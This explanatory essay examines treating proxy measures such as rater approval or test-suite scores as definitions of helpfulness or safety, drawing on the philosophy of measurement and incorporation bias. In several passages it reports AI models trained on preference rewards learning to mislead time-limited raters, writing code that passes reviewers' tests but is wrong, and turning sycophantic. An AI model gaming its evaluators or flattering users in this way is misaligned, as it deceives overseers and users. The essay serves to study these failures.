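# Proxy measures used as definitions in AI evaluation and specification

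## What it means to use a measure as a definition

AI developers want systems that are helpful, safe or intelligent, but they cannot measure those properties directly. They instead measure something related, such as the share of exam questions a system answers correctly or the ratings people give its replies. The property someone wants to know about or bring about is the *target property*. A *proxy* is something measurable that is used in place of the target property but may not always match it. For example, a school grade is a proxy for what a pupil has learned, but a pupil who copies her neighbour's answers can get a good grade without learning the material.

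Almost all empirical work needs proxies, and using one need not be a mistake. The problem arises when people treat the proxy as the target property itself rather than as a sign of it. If "safe" means "passes the safety test", then any system that passes is safe, and no later accident could count as evidence that it was unsafe. Physicists and psychologists have argued since the 1920s over when scientists may define a quantity by the way they measure it. AI developers face the same question, with the added complication that they also train systems to score well on the measure.

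### Three claims in one sentence

Chatbot developers work with something close to the definition "a helpful answer is one that raters mark as helpful". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company Anthropic turned a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, into an assistant. The researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to talk with the model. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers reminded workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them interpret the word "helpful" "as they see fit".

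The sentence about raters could mean any of three things. The *evidence claim* is that a good rating gives us some reason to believe the answer was helpful, since people can often tell when they have been helped. The *substitute claim* is that, for a stated purpose, developers may go by the rating without asking whether the answer was helpful. For example, a team that must choose between two versions of a chatbot this week might sensibly agree to ship whichever one the raters prefer. The *definition claim* is that being helpful and being rated helpful are the same thing.

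As long as raters judge well, people who disagree about these claims would still collect the same ratings and train the same chatbot. The claims lead to different conclusions only when an answer fools a rater. Bai and colleagues saw this happen when raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Suppose a user asks where to find a tax form, and the chatbot replies confidently with a dead link. A rater who does not click on the link marks the reply as helpful.

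On the evidence claim, the rating is wrong because the reply did not help. The developer learns that raters don't click on links, and trusts their ratings a little less where links are involved. On the substitute claim, the case falls outside the purpose for which the team agreed to go by ratings. The team wanted a quick choice between two chatbots and never agreed to find out whether links work. If dead links turn out to matter, the team has to reopen the question that the agreement had allowed it to close. On the definition claim, the reply was helpful, and the rater made no error because her rating is what makes the reply helpful. The user may have some other complaint, but not that the reply didn't help him.

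Researchers can count how often this happens if they have another way to tell which answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The correct answers came from panels of three to five people who had read without a time limit. After the researchers trained the model on a measure of human preference, raters approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models were small even by 2024 standards, so these percentages may not hold for current systems.

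However, anyone who holds the definition claim must conclude that this experiment found no problem. If "correct" replaces "helpful" in that claim, an answer is correct whenever the three-minute raters approve it. Raters then cannot accept a wrong answer, so the rate at which they do so is zero both before and after training, and all of the rise in approval counts as improvement.

A defender of the definition claim may reply that a helpful answer is one that careful raters with plenty of time, not hurried ones, would approve. This definition is better, presumably because careful raters are mistaken less often. But if raters can be mistaken about whether an answer is helpful, helpfulness is a target property separate from their approval. One could still hold that helpfulness consists in what fully informed people would endorse. Nobody has collected ratings from fully informed people, however,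 so the ratings developers have would still be evidence of helpfulness rather than its definition.

Disagreement between raters causes a similar problem. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers picked the same reply only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If ratings are evidence of helpfulness, this is unwelcome but understandable, because at least one group is often wrong or the two replies are often about equally good. If ratings define helpfulness, the definition has to specify whose ratings count, because otherwise a reply that raters disagree about is both more and less helpful than the alternative.

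Few people assert the definition claim when asked directly. Bai and colleagues rejected it, writing that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what the words mean. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, rejects it more plainly. It defines helpfulness not as "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" but as something that reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions". People more often introduce the definition claim when they summarize results. A research team writes that ratings went up, and the next person reports that helpfulness went up, without anyone having argued that the two are the same.

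### Conditions and kinds of definition

In logic, a condition is *sufficient* for a property if everything that meets the condition has the property, and *necessary* if nothing has the property without meeting the condition. Being an elephant is sufficient for being an animal but not necessary, because cats are animals too. Defining helpfulness as a good rating makes a good rating both necessary and sufficient for helpfulness. The dead link is a reason to doubt that a good rating is sufficient, and an honest "I don't know" that spares the user a false lead but is marked down by an impatient rater is a reason to doubt that a good rating is necessary.

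Yet even a perfect match would not establish the definition claim. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which every seminar Lambert attends is good. His contributions might be so insightful that they make the seminars good, or he might hardly speak but have an almost unerring knack for choosing good ones. In the first case his presence is the reason why a seminar is good, while in the second it is only a reason for thinking so. Attendance records might look the same either way. A competent rater is like the Lambert with the knack, in that she marks an answer as helpful because it is. According to the definition claim, the answer is instead helpful because she marked it that way.

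Whether a fooled rater refutes a definition depends on what the definition is for. *Definitions* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a *descriptive definition* as one that spells out a meaning and aims to fit existing usage. The most obvious objection to such a definition is an actual counterexample, but a merely possible one is enough if the definition has higher ambitions. If the sentence about raters is meant to describe what English speakers mean by "helpful", a single rater who approves a response without noticing its dead link is enough to refute it.

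A *stipulative definition* is a decision to use a word in a stated sense, with no commitment to earlier use, so it can't be refuted. If a paper defines "helpful" as "preferred by our crowdworkers", an answer they prefer is helpful in that sense even if it contains a dead link. But researchers can't assume that what is true of helpfulness in the ordinary sense, for instance that a helpful answer tends to leave the person who asked better off, is also true in the stipulated sense until somebody shows it. The common error is to stipulate a definition in the methods section and then use the word's ordinary meaning in the conclusion.

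*Explication* lies between the two. It deliberately replaces a vague concept with a more exact one meant to serve the same purposes. An explication may depart from ordinary usage, but critics can still ask whether it serves those purposes. They can criticize a well-stated substitute claim in the same way, because it names a purpose.

An *operational definition* gives a term's meaning as a procedure and its result. For example, "more helpful" might be defined by showing a worker two replies, asking which is more helpful and recording the choice. The physicist P. W. Bridgman put the idea starkly in 1927, calling a concept "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). Working scientists often use the phrase more loosely, for an exact statement of how they measured something, and in that sense an operational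 definition commits them to no more than the evidence claim. The word "operational" describes only the form of a definition, so its author may be describing usage, stipulating a new sense or proposing an explication.

### Evaluation and specification

Developers use proxy measures in *evaluation*, to learn about a system, and in *specification*, to tell a system what to do.

AI evaluation usually relies on *benchmarks*. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the scoring rule gives credit for answers that exactly match the correct one. The score is a proxy, and its *construct validity* is how well it supports claims about reasoning.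 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined the phenomenon, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. The remaining fifth or so of the benchmarks had no definition, so readers have little besides the task and the score to work out what the benchmark's name means, and can easily adopt the definition claim without deciding to.

Specification instead uses a measure to train the model. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which together determine how probable each possible reply is. In reinforcement learning, the developer presents a prompt, the model writes replies, and a rule called the *reward function* gives each reply a score. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring replies less probable. Training a system to maximise a number means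 repeating this process many times. The score is the only information about what the developer wanted that the procedure uses, so when the score comes from a proxy, the proxy has become a *proxy objective*.

People cannot rate replies fast enough to supply all these numbers, so developers commonly train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. Bai and colleagues trained theirs on workers' choices between pairs of replies. The reward model gives each reply a score, and if one reply scores higher than another by Δ, the predicted probability that a worker prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two. The score serves as the reward when the language model is trained.

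Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: what the developers want, such as correct answers; the ratings that people with limited time give; and the reward used in training. The ratings are a proxy for correctness and the reward is a proxy for the ratings, and either proxy can fail. In one test pair that Anthropic's researchers wrote by hand, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gets the numbers wrong, giving 270 electors in total instead of 538. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored the fluent reply much higher.

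Suppose that raters slightly overvalue confident answers. In an evaluation, a developer who trusts the ratings will think too highly of a confident chatbot. That may lead to a bad decision, but the chatbot does not change, and someone who checks the facts can correct the developer's opinion. When the same ratings specify the training goal, training makes confident replies more likely, whether or not they are true, because raters score them higher. Replies whose ratings do not match their helpfulness, which were once occasional, therefore become more common. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law.

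Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows the difference in a single measure. Their reviewers, students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and typically tried it on two or three simple test cases. The researchers based a training reward on that habit, giving a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The reviewers misjudged 31.3% of the model's programs before this training and 45.7% after it. Their procedure and time limit were the same, but the model now wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test they devised. The reviewers' check had been mediocre evidence of correctness, and it became much worse evidence once the model was trained on a reward so similar to it.

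The same sort of measure can also be used both to train a model and to evaluate it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the launch it had also tried the new model on a small number of users, looking at such clicks among other results, and these users seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good too. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and launched the update, then began to withdraw it within days.

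OpenAI's early assessment of its own product named several changes that may have combined to cause the failure, so the whole failure cannot be attributed to users' clicks. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the model's shift towards them. If so, the trial with users was unlikely to expose the fault, because it measured the kind of approval that training had just taught the model to win. The testers had no number to set against the trial's results, only an impression that the model was not behaving as it should. If users' approval were the definition of a good reply, that impression could not have been right. OpenAI has since committed to holding back a launch on the basis of such impressions, even when trials with users look good.

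## Operational definitions and the arguments about them

A version of the definition claim had a serious defence in physics, although the claim looks weak when applied to helpfulness. In the 1920s Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the 1946 Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, argued that physicists should define their concepts by the operations they use to measure them. He wanted to keep physicists from repeating a kind of mistake they had already made.

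### Why Bridgman wanted definitions by procedure

One reason came from Bridgman's laboratory, where he kept working at pressures beyond the range of existing gauges. Kemble, Birch and Holton (1970), in *Bridgman, Percy Williams*, report that above 3,000 atmospheres someone first had to devise and calibrate the instruments. By 1910 he was reaching 20,000 atmospheres. An ordinary gauge would have failed at that pressure, so a physicist who reports such a figure has to say what he did to measure it.

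The other reason was Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, which Bridgman first studied closely when he had to take over a colleague's courses in 1914. Isaac Newton had written that absolute time "flows equably without regard to anything external", and physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or don't, for every observer. Einstein asked how anyone could tell. He proposed letting light travel from each event to the midpoint between them, and calling the events simultaneous if the two beams arrive together. An observer moving along the line between the events is heading towards one beam and away from the other, so the same test can give her a different answer.

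Bridgman thought that if physicists had asked what they do when they judge distant events to be simultaneous, they would have noticed that the judgement involves an observer and allowed that her motion might matter. In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) generalised this, writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". By this rule, absolute time is meaningless rather than merely non-existent, since every way of measuring time compares one thing with another. The rule also implies that a concept has no meaning in conditions where nobody can yet carry out the operations.

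Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, you lay a rod against it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod along to the mark, and count how many times it fits. You could measure a moving street car the same way by climbing aboard with the rod. This is impossible with a star, so Einstein used another procedure for moving objects. Observers with synchronised clocks stand along the object's path, two of them note where its ends are at the same moment, and they then measure the distance between those two places with a rod. The two procedures agree for an object at rest but give different results for a very fast one, because Einstein's length depends on the object's speed and the length measured on board, as far as anyone can tell, does not. In Bridgman's view, "length" means something different in each procedure, so neither result is a faulty version of the other.

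Bridgman applied this to more ordinary cases too. Surveyors measure large areas of land by sighting along beams of light and calculating distances from angles, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and that ordinary geometry holds. He called the result "optical" length, as opposed to the "tactual" length that a rod gives, and thought that strictly the two should have different names. In practice he allowed one name because nobody had detected a numerical difference between them. He regarded the shared name as a convenience that a more accurate experiment could end at any time, and he wanted physicists to remember where the "joints" in their concepts were.

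Under Bridgman's rule, two procedures can share a name only where their results agree. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers often preferred different replies, so by his rule they were applying two concepts of helpfulness.

### Boring on intelligence tests

The psychologist Edwin Boring had made a similar proposal four years earlier, when Americans were arguing about what intelligence tests show. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake the test for "a measure like a foot rule". In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring (1923) answered the question of what the numbers mean with a sentence psychologists still quote: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

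Boring was more cautious than the sentence suggests. He called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word, and expected later research to extend it. He wanted a starting point close to what psychologists had observed, which was mostly facts about scores. People who take a test twice get similar scores. Different tests rank the same people in roughly the same order. Children's scores rise, on average, until they are about 14, but each child tends to keep the same rank among children of the same age.

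However, Boring soon goes beyond his own definition. He writes that no test measures pure intelligence, because each also measures some special ability such as arithmetic. But if intelligence is whatever the tests test, then skill at arithmetic is part of it. Boring is now treating intelligence as a common factor that explains why scores on different tests are correlated. Unlike a definition, this is a hypothesis about what causes the scores, and it could be false.

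The same thing happens with Boring's claim that intelligence is largely "predetermined at five years of age". His evidence is that children's ranks change little after that age. In the narrow sense of "intelligence", the claim means only that children who score well at five tend to score well later. A parent would naturally take it to mean that a five-year-old's ability to think and learn is more or less settled, which the scores don't show. Boring knew of the danger, since he complained that the phrase "mental age" misled people and mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low on the tests. Even so, his conclusion sounds important mainly because readers take "intelligence" in its ordinary sense.

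### Objections and replies

Raters can't be wrong about helpfulness if their ratings define it, and in general a procedure can't mismeasure a concept that it defines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on operationalism, the philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 1972 that extreme operationalism makes every measuring method automatically valid.

An operationalist can reply that people still make mistakes in following the procedure. Bridgman noted that the rod must be at a standard temperature, so someone who measures a house with a hot rod has made such a mistake. A metal rod expands in the heat and fits along the wall fewer times. If length were just the number of times this rod fits, the house would have become shorter. Physicists say instead that the rod has become longer, which makes sense only if the house has a length apart from that count. An operationalist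 could add a correction for heat to the procedure, but would have no reason to prefer the corrected procedure to the uncorrected one.

Bridgman later admitted that his statement about concepts and operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists influenced by him came to judge a measure by how well it fits the rest of a concept's meaning, which assumes that the concept means more than the measure.

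A related complaint is that operationalism creates far too many concepts. In *Operationism again*, Christopher Green attributes it to L. J. Russell, who reviewed Bridgman's book in 1928. If a ruler and a surveyor's instrument give us two concepts of length, then so do two rulers, two people using the same ruler, or one person using it on two different days. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that science aims at a simple, unified account of nature, and could never give one with endless concepts of length and temperature.

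Bridgman accepted much of this. He doubted that nature was as unified as Hempel hoped, and thought scientists should show that two methods measure the same thing instead of assuming it. He could also say that experience shows it doesn't matter which ruler we use, so we may treat measuring with any ruler as the same procedure. Green counters that agreement between procedures means nothing unless there is something for them to agree about. A thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his waist might both read 37, but nobody would conclude that they measure the same quantity.

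A single match like that could easily be a coincidence. If rods and light beams give the same distances across thousands of fields, the obvious explanation is that both respond to how far apart things are. Bridgman accepted this agreement as a reason to use the same name for both procedures' results, but it is also evidence that there is something to measure besides the procedures. He could still insist that this evidence covers only the distances both procedures can measure.

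Operationalism also makes it hard to say that an instrument has improved. Bridgman replaced an early pressure gauge, based on the electrical resistance of mercury, with one that used manganin alloy wire. He also revised his early figures for how much certain materials shrink under pressure. On a strict reading of his rule, the old figures needed no revision, because they correctly described pressure as defined by the mercury gauge, while the new ones described a different quantity.

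Bridgman required a new procedure to give the same results as the old one, within experimental error, wherever scientists can use both. That explains why physicists may still use the word "pressure" for what a new pressure gauge measures. It doesn't explain why they should trust the new gauge and correct the old figures when a more accurate experiment reveals a difference. For that they need the idea of a pressure that both gauges were built to measure and that one measures better.

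Finally, many useful terms have no measuring procedure of their own. One of Bridgman's examples was the stress inside a solid body, which physicists calculate from theory because they can't put a gauge there. Einstein saw no need for every statement in a theory to have its own test. Bridgman agreed, provided that the theory as a whole connects with measurement somewhere, and he counted pencil-and-paper calculation as a kind of operation. The physicist Henry Margenau objected that if operations include calculation and thought, nearly any concept qualifies and the demand for operations becomes trivial, while limiting them to laboratory procedures excludes too much good physics.

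Psychologists mostly kept the phrase "operational definition" but dropped the doctrine that a concept means only the operations used to measure it. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes how students learn to "operationally define" anger using measures such as blood pressure or loudness of voice. Nobody who does this thinks a man has become angry because running upstairs raised his blood pressure.

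Bridgman's warning about applying a concept to new situations still holds despite all these objections. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in short English conversations, calls it safe, and then uses the same word for the chatbot when it runs unattended for a day with access to someone's email. Nobody has tested it in the second situation. Even someone who thinks "safe" means more than any test can agree with Bridgman that the old test is little evidence about the new use until somebody checks whether the results carry over.

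### Explication as a middle position

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap also wanted exact concepts, but he didn't require a concept to be identical with a procedure. His method, explication, replaces a vague word with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, one first uses examples to make clear which uses of the old word matter, then judges the replacement by four criteria, all of which are matters of degree.

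- *Similarity*: the new concept should preserve the intended uses of the old one, though it need not apply to exactly the same things.
- *Exactness*: the rules for using the new concept should be clearer than the old ones, and ideally belong to a well-defined system of terms.
- *Fruitfulness*: the new concept should be useful in further inquiry, for instance in stating general laws.
- *Simplicity*: among candidates that do equally well on the other criteria, we should choose the simplest.

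The criteria can conflict. People once called whales fish, and biologists stopped because a concept of fish that excludes whales supports better generalisations, even though it is less similar to the old one. Moving from "warm" to "warmer than" to "25 degrees" gained exactness and kept enough of the old use that we still recognise the subject.

Carnap's explication of *confirmation* distinguishes two things scientists can mean when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. Let P(H) be the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(H | E) its probability given the evidence. In the first sense, the evidence confirms the hypothesis if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). In the second, it does so only if P(H | E) exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. Suppose a positive test raises a patient's chance of having a disease from 1% to 10%. The result confirms the disease in the first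 sense but not in the second, and a doctor who confuses the two might order an unnecessary operation. Ordinary English does not settle which sense is meant, so both definitions improve on the ordinary term, and neither is the only correct one.

Boring's definition meets some of these criteria better than others. It is simple, and it is exact once somebody lists the tests. Its fruitfulness depends on what else the scores predict, which researchers can investigate. It loses a good deal of similarity, since it gives a low rating to surgeons whose colleagues would presumably have called them intelligent. Anyone who offered the definition as an explication would have to argue that the gain is worth this loss. Saying that intelligence simply is what the tests test leaves no room for that argument.

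Peter Strawson, another philosopher, objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that such problems often come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once we have clearer terms. His reply is convincing for confirmation, where some of the puzzles came from mixing up two ideas, but less so where the original question was clear enough. A parent who asks whether a toy is safe wants to know whether it will hurt her child, and replacing "safe" with a more exact term that means something else won't tell her that.

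### The stipulation dilemma

These objections can be combined into a dilemma for anyone who defines a familiar word by a measure. In the reconstruction below, much of step 2 comes from Gillies's point about automatic validity, and step 3 is close to Strawson's complaint.

1. Someone offers a measure as the definition of a word that people already use. Either the measure alone now fixes what the word means, or the word keeps at least part of its earlier meaning.
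2. If the measure alone fixes the meaning, a high score guarantees that the word applies.
3. But this guarantee rests on a decision about how to use a word. It gives us no reason to think that high scorers have the property the word used to name.
4. If the word keeps part of its earlier meaning, something could score high and still lack what the word describes. Whether that happens is a question of fact, and the score alone can't answer it.
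5. Either way, anyone who wants to infer the earlier property from a high score needs independent evidence that the two go together.

The argument does not apply to words that were defined by a procedure from the start. A licensed driver is someone who holds a licence, so a valid licence is all the evidence we need that she is licensed. It does not establish that she is a safe driver, because people had an idea of safe driving before there were driving tests.

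Suppose a company collects 1,000 dangerous requests and defines a model as "safe" if it refuses at least 990 of them. Its new model refuses 995. The company reasons that the model is safe, that safe models rarely help people hurt each other, and that this model will therefore rarely do so. The argument seems to work only because "safe" changes its meaning halfway through. Under the company's definition, the model is safe by definition, but nobody has checked whether models that meet this definition rarely help people hurt each other. If "safe" has its ordinary meaning, it is close to a truism that safe models rarely do so, but the company now needs evidence that its model is safe.

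Suppose users find after the release that the model gives dangerous instructions when asked in Welsh, a language the suite did not cover. A company that keeps its definition can still call the model safe, but it can no longer tell customers that safe models are unlikely to cause harm. To keep telling them that, it has to admit that the suite missed something.

The company might answer that it was proposing an explication. That is a better position, but it still requires evidence. By Carnap's criteria, the new concept has to preserve the uses of "safe" that matter for deciding on a release, mainly to pick out models that are unlikely to do harm. The company would have to show that models that pass do less harm than models that fail. It might instead make only the substitute claim, and adopt a pass as its rule for releasing models without saying anything about harm. It would then have to justify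 that rule, and the obvious reason is again about harm.

A stronger reply is that the dilemma treats meanings as too rigid. Scientists often revise meanings through measurement. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, summarises the philosopher Hasok Chang's account of temperature, in which people began with a rough idea of hot and cold, built instruments that made the idea more precise, and used the improved idea to build better instruments. No one had to choose at the outset between keeping the old meaning and stipulating a new one. Today we trust a thermometer over our skin. On this view, people could come to trust a safety suite over their present notions of safety in the same way.

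Perhaps they could, and the first step of the dilemma allows a word to keep only part of its earlier meaning. But people came to trust thermometers because the readings fit most of what they already knew, such as that a pot gets hotter over a fire. If an instrument had shown the pot getting colder, they would have blamed the instrument. Each revision kept enough of the old meaning to test the next instrument against, so no measure fixed the meaning alone. A company could revise "safe" in the same gradual way, as long as it treated accidents as evidence against its test suite. For instance, it might learn from its tests to distinguish a model that refuses dangerous requests from one that does nothing dangerous on its own initiative.

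Safety may also be harder to define than temperature. Tal doubts that repeated refinement will settle what questionnaires about well-being should measure, because part of that question is ethical. The same seems true of safety. If a model gives a frightened user blunt medical advice, someone has to decide whether frightening him counts as a harm before judging whether the model passed, and making the test more precise won't settle that question.

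## How to recognise circular justification

A company that calls its model safe because the model passed a test suite still needs independent evidence that models that pass do less harm. It might ask reviewers to read each model's conversations and decide which models are harmful, then check how often the reviewers agree with the suite. Agreement would be good evidence unless the reviewers looked up the suite's results before deciding, because the company would then be partly comparing the suite with itself.

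A *circular justification* supports a claim with evidence that already depends on accepting the claim. It is hard to spot because the people who assume the claim are often not the ones who draw the conclusion. For example, an engineer might show reviewers an evaluation suite's results to save them time. A manager who reads months later that reviewers confirmed the suite may not know that they had seen its results.

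### Circles in definitions, arguments and sources

A *circular definition* uses the word that it defines. "A helpful answer is one that raters mark as helpful" seems to be an example, since it doesn't explain what "helpful" means. A developer can remove the word by defining a helpful answer as one for which raters press the left-hand button. The definition is no longer circular as written, but raters need to know when to press the button, and their instructions will have to include "helpful" or equivalent wording.

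A *circular argument* has its conclusion among its premises. For example, someone might argue that a benchmark measures reasoning because models that reason well get high scores on it, and then cite those scores as evidence that the models reason well. The philosopher William Alston calls this logical circularity, and points out in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) that such an argument is valid, because every claim follows from itself. But it can't establish anything, because anyone entitled to the premise already has the conclusion.

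Alston was more interested in what he calls *epistemic circularity*, where you rely on a source of belief to collect the evidence that the source is reliable. This kind of circle doesn't show up in the premises. Suppose you want to know whether you can trust your senses. You check many beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and find that 97% were true. You never used the reliability of the senses as a premise, but you relied on your senses to check the beliefs. For example, you had to look to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Even if you had used a camera, somebody would have had to look at the photograph.

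Alston partly defends such arguments. He thinks someone can have good reason to believe there is a goldfinch if she sees one and nothing suggests she is mistaken. She doesn't first have to show that eyesight is reliable. If she did, she would presumably also have to show that eyesight backed by such a proof is reliable, and so on forever. So she can form many well-founded beliefs by looking, and infer from them that her eyes are reliable. The argument won't persuade anyone who seriously doubts the senses, since they will doubt its premises too. And if she insists on proving every premise before using it, she will soon need the reliability of her eyes as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular.

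But the same defence is available for sources nobody should trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later remark that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a crystal-ball gazer can use its record to show that it is. This kind of argument doesn't help us tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because it would look the same in both cases.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with a driver called Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, although she has no evidence that it is. Whenever it reads "full", she believes it, and notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full. After many such notes, she finds that the gauge was right every time and concludes that it is reliable. On some theories of knowledge, she now knows this, because each step used a process that is in fact reliable. Vogel takes this as a reason to reject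 those theories. Her notes would have been just as perfect if the needle had been stuck, whether or not Vogel is right about knowledge.

Roxanne also has less excuse than someone who relies on her eyes to check her eyes. Nobody can check the senses as a whole without using them, but Roxanne could check her fuel gauge by driving to a petrol station and seeing how much fuel the tank takes. Most tests of AI systems can also be checked in another way, and usually the only objection is that it would take longer or cost more.

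### Four ways a test can presuppose its property

A test can assume the property it is meant to detect in at least four ways, and not all of them affect the evidence it provides.

Sometimes a definition uses the term it is meant to define. A guide for people who grade a chatbot's answers might define a harmful answer as one likely to harm somebody. This doesn't explain what harm is, and it won't help graders with borderline cases, such as an answer that upsets a user but does him good. The guide therefore fails as a definition, but the circularity does no further damage. Graders who already understand the word can still follow the guide, and their grades may still be good evidence.

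In other tests, the judge must already have the concept. Asking a rater which answers are helpful isn't circular, even though she must know what helpfulness is, because she doesn't need to know beforehand whether a particular answer is helpful. Similarly, a birdwatcher needs the concept of a goldfinch to report one outside the window, and her report is still good evidence that one is there. But ratings don't define helpfulness, just as her reports don't define what a goldfinch is. The same is true of any competent judge, including a language model that grades other models, as long as somebody has checked the judge's competence by some means other than its own verdicts.

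A more serious problem arises when the labels used to check a test come partly from the test itself. If a company checks its filter for harmful answers against labels that the filter helped to produce, agreement between them is little or no evidence that the filter is accurate. The filter may still be useful, and its flags may still be good evidence of harm, but the company needs independent labels to find out how good that evidence is.

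Finally, some tests work only on subjects that already have the property being tested. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it would be ridiculous to judge a man's honesty by asking him about it, since he would say he was honest either way. Similarly, if a developer asks a model whether it is honest, an honest model will say yes, but so will a dishonest model that has learned to seem honest. The developer can rely on the answer only if she already knows that the model is honest, which is what she was trying to find out.

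A test can still be good if it works only on subjects with the property. The written instruction "draw a cross in the bottom left corner" works only on people who can read, and it is a good test of reading because people who can't read are unlikely to draw the cross. The question about honesty is a bad test because a dishonest model can give the passing answer as easily as an honest one.

### Incorporation bias

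For decades, medical researchers have studied the problem of labels that come from the test being evaluated. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a *reference standard*, the verdict they treat as correct. When the test result helps to decide that verdict, they call the resulting error *incorporation bias*. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study in which two cardiologists read the charts of emergency patients, including their chest x-rays, and decided which of them had heart failure. The researchers then reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues say, this shows only that the cardiologists gave a lot of weight to heart size.

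In that study, the x-ray was one of several influences. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports complete overlap in three studies of how well police officers detect drug impairment, which used the same field sobriety test both to judge impairment and to check that judgment.

An AI company could easily make this mistake. Suppose its chatbot has given 1,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful. An automatic filter catches 70% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it flags 140 harmful answers and 80 harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 140 out of 220, or 64%.

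The company doesn't know which 200 answers are harmful, so it hires a reviewer. To be safe, it counts an answer as harmful if either the filter or the reviewer flags it. All 220 of the filter's flags are therefore correct by definition, and its precision is 100%. The rule may be a sensible way to decide which answers to block, but it can't measure the filter's precision. Under the same rule, a filter that flagged 220 answers at random would also have 100% precision, although only about 44 of those answers would be harmful.

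The company should instead use the reviewer's verdict alone, and hide the filter's flags from her. Suppose she catches 80% of the harmful answers (her *sensitivity*) and correctly passes 95% of the harmless ones (her *specificity*). Suppose her mistakes are also independent of the filter's, so she is no more likely to misjudge an answer the filter got wrong than any other. She then flags 112 of the 140 harmful answers that the filter flagged, and 4 of the 80 harmless ones. She agrees with 116 of the filter's 220 flags, so its precision appears to be 53%.

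This score is too low, because some of the reviewer's mistakes count against the filter. But it is much more useful than the perfect score. The reviewer would agree with only about 20% of the random filter's flags, so we can use her verdicts to tell a good filter from a useless one.

Kohn and colleagues say that a test and an imperfect standard more often go wrong on the same cases, such as mild or early disease, than make independent mistakes. Here, the filter and the reviewer might both miss dangerous advice written in a calm, professional tone. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, the reviewer flags all 140 of the harmful answers that the filter caught, and her 40 false alarms are all among the filter's 80. She then agrees with 180 of the filter's 220 flags, so its precision appears to be 82%, even though she never saw its flags.

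| What the company counts as harmful | Filter's flags that count as right | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are in fact harmful | 140 of 220 | 64% | 70% | 90% |
| Flagged by the filter or the reviewer | 220 of 220 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Flagged by the reviewer, independent mistakes | 116 of 220 | 53% | 58% | 87% |
| Flagged by the reviewer, overlapping mistakes | 180 of 220 | 82% | 90% | 95% |

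Kohn and colleagues give a real case of overlapping mistakes. Researchers examined 212 patients with severe coughs and concluded that 27 had whooping cough. A test for the bacterium's DNA detected 10 of the 27, or 37%. The traditional standard, growing the bacterium in a laboratory, detected only 8, and the DNA test was positive in 5 of those 8. Using the traditional standard would have put the DNA test's sensitivity at 62.5% rather than 37%, because the two methods tended to miss the same patients.

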